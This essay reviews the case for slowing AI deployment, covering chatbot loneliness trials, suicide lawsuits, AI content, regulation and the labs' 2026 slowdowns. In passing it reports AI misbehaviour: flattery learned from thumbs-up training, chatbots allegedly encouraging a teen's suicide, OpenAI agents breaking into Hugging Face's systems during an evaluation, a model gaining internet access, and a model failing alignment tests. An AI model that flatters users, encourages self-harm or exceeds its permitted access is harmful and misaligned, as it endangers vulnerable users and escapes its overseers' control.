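The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a university-led study that randomly assigned 296 new students to spend two weeks texting a stranger in their year, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did and improved students' moods, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggested that people also need to support others, and a chatbot doesn't need support. First-year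 students are surrounded by potential friends, and the researchers thought an isolated elderly person might benefit more from a chatbot.

An earlier trial also found little effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, with three weeks of word games. The 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or social health, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and the word games were more habit-forming.

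In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 for two weeks and 319 for one day, and used a browser extension to block the main sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and the difference remained two weeks after participants went back to AI. The two-week group also saw more people face to face, but their mood and general well-being did not change.

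Of these participants, 84 percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than as a friend. Some said that without it they had started asking friends, relatives and colleagues for help again. Perhaps a chatbot can weaken people's ties just by being useful, a possibility the essay did not discuss. The result is fragile, though. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, notes that the researchers had sized the study to detect an effect three times as large and that their main analysis departed from their registered plan, although the original analysis gave similar estimates. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

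None of the trials lasted longer than about a month, and most tested ordinary people on a fixed schedule. The evidence on committed users is observational and suggests worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship with lower well-being, partly through less contact with people, but only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) described a related study in which people with few friends who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. Sharing secrets with AI companions was also associated with lower well-being, although sharing them with friends usually does people good (Stanford University, 2026). This may be because unhappy people have more to confide. Still, if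 serious harm is concentrated in a small group of isolated people, trials of the general public would mostly miss it.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

Some families say this happened. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports as fact that a chatbot encouraged him to act on his suicidal impulses, but this was an allegation that no jury ruled on. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. Character.AI has restricted users under 18 and moved to end their open-ended chats.

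In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence and that it cut short the model's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that Adam had misused the product and got around its safeguards. Seven more suits were filed against the company the same month. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and needed strengthening in long conversations, the kind an attached user has. OpenAI later reported more than 95 percent reliability in long conversations, on a test it had designed.

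Harris and Raskin's Center for Humane Technology has given expert advice to the families' side in both the Garcia and Raine cases, so its public comments on them come from a participant.

### The flood, and who reads it

Harari and colleagues expected AI to "gush out a flood of new cultural artifacts." Giansiracusa, who disliked much else in the essay, found this plausible. He was not sure that AI would produce great art, but thought it likely to produce the consumer hits that capitalism selects for.

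AI-made text and music spread quickly. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 web articles and estimated in October 2025 that AI was writing about half of new ones. The streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, or 34 percent of uploads.

Audiences were much smaller. Graphite found that people had written 86 percent of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. On Deezer, AI-made tracks drew about 0.5 percent of streams, and the company judged up to 70 percent of those streams fraudulent, played by bots to collect royalties. The gap between uploads and streams exaggerates the failure, because streams include decades of old favourites and most new songs by humans find no listeners either. The consumer hits Giansiracusa discussed have also begun to appear. In November 2025 an AI-made song credited to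 Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, though that takes only a few thousand sales.

Counting articles and songs also leaves out the chats themselves. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 29 percent of use, information-seeking 24 percent and writing 24 percent. Each answer is machine-made text that one reader has asked for and will probably read. The essay's image of people seeing reality through a prism made by a nonhuman intelligence fits these chats much better than it fits unread articles. A chatbot writes the answer itself instead of ranking what other people have written, as a social media feed does. That is a bigger change than Giansiracusa allowed when he saw only an expansion of what algorithms already did on social media.

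### Scripture and law

A month after the essay, Harari wrote in The Economist that the world might soon see the first cults whose revered texts had a nonhuman author. He contrasted them with QAnon, whose cryptic messages were written by people and only spread by bots. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the passage.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. In January 2026, AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted scripture for a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Most of its followers were also agents, and their human owners could tell them what to post, so it is hard to know how much of it was a joke. A more serious case involved human users. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the writer Adele Lopez collected examples of people who posted mystical texts about spirals and awakening that their chatbots, mostly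 GPT-4o, had written. They revered these texts and urged others to feed them to their own chatbots, but they had little that resembled a church.

It is unclear how often chatbots encourage such beliefs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any large population have these conditions, so the figure is weak evidence on whether ChatGPT causes them.

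AI-drafted law arrived within months of the essay. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it, which its sponsor revealed afterwards. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and revise its laws. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. In all three cases people still had to approve the text, but the Brazilian vote shows that approval can be a weak check. That problem predates AI, since legislators have long voted for bills that lobbyists wrote and that few of them had read.

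### Chess and the bank vaults

Harari and colleagues pointed out that no human can hope to beat a computer at chess, and asked what would happen when the same became true of "art, politics or religion." Giansiracusa replied that this was a huge leap, since nobody has defined winning in those fields.

AI has since overtaken humans in mathematics, as it had in chess. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and computer proof checkers confirmed a formal version. An AI can keep trying until its proof passes a checker, but no checker can determine whether a poem is good or a law is just.

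But Giansiracusa's reply is weaker than it looks, because companies can train an AI on any score they like, including a bad one. They could use a song's streams, a politician's votes or a chatbot's thumbs-up clicks. In chess, the score is what the players want. Thumbs-up clicks were only a proxy for what GPT-4o's users wanted, and training on them produced flattery. Sam, the chatbot in the Canadian trial, was better than the students at expressing empathy but left its users as lonely as before. AI may well become unbeatable on the scores people use for art, politics and religion, and the results could be bad because those scores are poor measures.

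The essay also said AI was seizing the key to civilization "from bank vaults to holy sepulchers." The reference to bank vaults gained some literal support on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI issued a *Joint statement* on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which both companies now plan to adopt by mid-2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. So AI has not broken bank security, and its progress in that direction came through mathematics, not through deceiving or befriending people.

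## The call to slow public deployment

Harari, Harris and Raskin wanted companies to release AI more slowly. They wrote that systems "with the power of GPT-4 and beyond" should not become entangled with billions of lives "at a pace faster than cultures can safely absorb them," and that world leaders should "buy time" to modernise 19th-century institutions. Harari worried about the speed because he thought people adapt well but slowly. At a London festival that September, he compared AI to an amoeba that could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years (Fortune, 2023).

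The request lacked most of what a government would need to act on it. Harari, Harris and Raskin named GPT-4 as the lower limit but gave no way to tell whether another system matched it. They didn't say who should enforce the slowdown or what should happen to a company that refused. They also didn't say how to tell when a culture had absorbed a technology, so the slowdown had no end point. Nor did they make clear whether ChatGPT should stay online in the meantime.

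### Two more specific versions

Two days before the essay appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that Harari and Harris both signed. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as the threshold.

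The letter set a threshold, an enforcer and a minimum length for the pause, but the pause applied only to training. The institute said that systems already on the market could stay there. Every lab could have obeyed the letter while putting GPT-4 into every school and office, which is what the essay warned against. Nobody paused, but no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, so the public would hardly have noticed a pause.

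A month later, in his Economist essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, Harari called for rigorous safety checks before companies release powerful AI tools. He wanted a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to run the checks. The first rule he proposed was that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. According to The Daily Beast, he has also suggested jailing technology executives who allow AI-generated profiles.

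| | The essay | The pause letter | Harari in The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What slows down | Public deployment | Training | Public deployment |
| Which systems | GPT-4's power "and beyond" | More powerful than GPT-4 | "Powerful AI tools" |
| Who enforces it | Nobody named | Labs, or else governments | A new regulator |
| When it ends | When cultures can absorb AI | After at least six months | When a tool is "made safe" |

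### Drugs and viruses

The essay compared AI companies with drug companies, which must test a medicine before selling it, and with biotech labs, which are not allowed to release new viruses to impress shareholders.

The drug comparison works for some harms to individuals. Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week experiment, much like a drug trial, that randomly assigned people to warmer or colder chatbots. A company could run a similar experiment before a release. A regulator could also have required a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI lacked when it released its flattering update in April 2025.

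Drug-style trials work badly for the harms that Harari and colleagues cared about most. Researchers can compare a thousand people who used a chatbot with a thousand who did not, but this will miss any harm that appears only once nearly everyone uses the product. To measure the effect on a democracy, they would need an identical democracy that never adopted AI, and none exists. A drug also stays the same after approval, while a company can change a chatbot overnight, so the regulator would have to decide which updates count as a new product.

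Harari's version also asks for more than drug regulators get. He wrote that drug companies must test for long-term side effects before release, but many of those emerge only after approval. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. After OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, it spent about seven months testing and adjusting the model before release. But OpenAI chose the tests and decided for itself whether the model had passed, which a drug company can't do.

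Nobody can call a virus back once it spreads, but a company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers. Among publicly deployed models, the comparison therefore fits only those that people have already downloaded. It also fits accidents inside a lab. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, from August 2026, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. The public wasn't using those agents, so slower public deployment would not have prevented the break-in.

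The institute's staff preferred the precedent of recombinant DNA. Biologists voluntarily halted some experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. That halt was easier to arrange because few labs could do the work and most relied on public grants, whereas the AI labs of 2023 had investors and paying customers.

### Growth and the laws that followed

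No general pause happened in 2023. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. By December 2026, more than a billion people were using AI.

It is less clear how many people depend on AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Volunteers in Zhao and colleagues' trial were willing to give up AI assistants for a small payment. Most of this use looks like a habit that people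 could still break, with software firms the most likely exception.

Several governments passed rules, but few of them can delay a release. Italy acted fastest. A week after the essay, its data protection authority used existing privacy law to force ChatGPT offline there. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check.

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to release a model. The Act is stricter about systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and exam marking, which must pass an assessment before sale, usually carried out by the company itself. These rules, the part of the Act most like a drug check, were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European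 Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for such uses. The Act also includes Harari's first rule, that people must be told when they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious, but this doesn't slow deployment.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. It did not give officials the power to stop a release, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

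California came closer to restricting deployment. A bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not restrict which models they release.

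The same thing happened with companion chatbots. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires their operators to disclose that users are talking to an AI, adopt a procedure for users who mention suicide, and remind known minors to take breaks. The same day he vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. The vetoed bill would have put the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does.

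China has the strictest check on deployment among the big AI powers. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security review before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The review covers political content as well as safety.

### The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies did slow down in 2026, but no law made them do it.

| Company and date | What it slowed | For how long |
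|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |
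| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the September pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced his company's measures and said no incident had prompted them.

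Only two rows of the table concern what the essay asked for. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra gave the public perhaps a month before the next model arrived. Anthropic's release pause could last longer, but the company still sells its existing models, including one released three weeks earlier, and cultures still have to absorb those.

Delaying training may not gain much time either. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. That is plausible if Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its rivals carry on as usual. But the estimate comes from a model of when AI becomes dangerous, and doesn't measure how much time a culture has to adapt.

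A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. A law would slow its competitors too, which matters a lot if companies keep deploying because they fear losing to each other.

### Whether it is too late

Harari and colleagues warned that once chaos had set in, it would be "too late to remedy it." By 2026, some reversals had occurred that could test this claim.

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A school ban can't stop children from using chatbots at home, but both districts decided they could withdraw a technology that was already established.

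OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o partly fits the essay's argument that entanglement makes a technology harder to withdraw. When OpenAI first removed the model in August 2025, attached users got it back within days. But the second removal, in February 2026, lasted, which shows that a company can wait and try again. OpenAI was also only replacing one chatbot with another, which is much easier than taking chatbots away.

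Even social media, the essay's example of a problem that nobody had fixed because institutions had become entangled with it, is less of a lost cause than it looked in 2023. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025. The essay's "too late" was too strong, but the reversals so far have been slow, partial and mostly for children, and nobody has yet tried one on businesses that rely on AI.

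### The objections

The Daily Beast objected that caution can do great harm. It blamed campaigners for raising carbon emissions by obstructing nuclear power, and for delaying genetically modified crops that could have saved children's sight and lives. It also mocked Harris for wrongly claiming that nobody had panicked about the bicycle.

These harms are real, but the list includes only cases where caution went wrong. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. We can't tell from past panics whether caution about AI would prove right or wrong. The harm from delay also depends on what a government slows. Scientists could keep using AI to look for drugs while a regulator held back a companion app, though companies would lose some of the income that pays for research.

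A stronger objection is that slowing deployment alone may work against the essay's own aim. OpenAI has long argued that society learns to live with AI through gradual public release. If companies keep training powerful models but stop releasing them, the public has less to adapt to and less idea of what is coming. Unreleased models found the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Slower deployment gives society useful time only if training also slows or outsiders can see what the companies have built, and the essay called for neither.

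Pierre Lemieux, writing for Econlib, distrusted the proposed regulator. He called it a "tragic illusion" to think the state would protect people from the robots, when it might use them against the disobedient. He preferred AI that many people and institutions could share. China reviews chatbots for political content, so he had reason to worry. An agency that licenses chatbots gains some influence over what they tell people about the government. But the FDA doesn't make the drugs it approves, and a regulator could stick to measurable harms such as encouraging suicide. Lemieux also doubted that AI could advance quickly, because of the cost. He was wrong, which weakens his case for leaving AI alone.

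Giansiracusa complained that the essay's hype advertised the AI companies, but he still supported a slowdown. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, made a similar complaint about the companies' chief executives. He saw their apocalyptic warnings as a "misdirection play" that makes them look like bystanders while they wait for global rules. He argued that if Amodei believed in a slower pace, as he had just written in a 3,800-word essay, he should slow down his own company.

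Eleven weeks later Amodei did some of that, so he did act on his warning. Harari had made a similar complaint in August, before Barrett's article appeared. In an interview quoted in Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Harari* (2026), he said the people leading the AI revolution call it inevitable because that frees them of responsibility.

The last objection is that slowing deployment would make the West lose to China. Harari, Harris and Raskin answered that uncontrolled deployment could itself make the West lose, and Harari added in The Economist that the resulting chaos would help autocrats. Neither piece gave evidence. China's own rules are a better reply, since China reviews chatbots before release and its companies still compete. But that reply doesn't apply to a pause in training, which does shrink a country's lead. The Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that six months was too short for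 others to catch up. By December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were only months behind the leading American ones, so a six-month pause would be riskier now. Barrett also rejected the China argument, which President Trump was using against calls for a slowdown.

### What the authors want now

Harris still thinks the race is the problem. He said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) in October that it will change once people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival. The organisation he founded with Raskin is among those listed on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

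Harari has become more specific on some points. At Davos in January 2026, he urged leaders to decide whether AI systems may own property, file lawsuits and run businesses, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. His warnings have also become easier to misreport. The Russian translation site ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026) introduced an August interview with The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, by reporting his warning that humanity could lose control of AI as early as 2028. But in the translated interview itself, he says AI will take over in ten years if the race continues, and that this isn't inevitable. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him more mildly as saying that by 2028 "we could have crossed some critical thresholds." ИноСМИ's summary probably exaggerates that remark.

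Harari's main concern has moved from releasing AI to building it. He told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that AI is not a tool but an agent that makes its own decisions. An agent can do damage before anyone sells it. On 5 October 2026 the journalist Maria Ressa asked him on a London stage whether AI development should stop or pause. "This is obviously not what we advocate," he replied, in the extract The Nerve published as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He wanted an end to the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and thought companies could concentrate on putting existing AI to good use.

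This is compatible with the pause letter, which also said it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general. It is harder to reconcile with the essay. He had thought GPT-4 too powerful to spread so quickly, but the AI that existed in October 2026 was far more powerful, and he said it could do a lot of good in places that included "your school."
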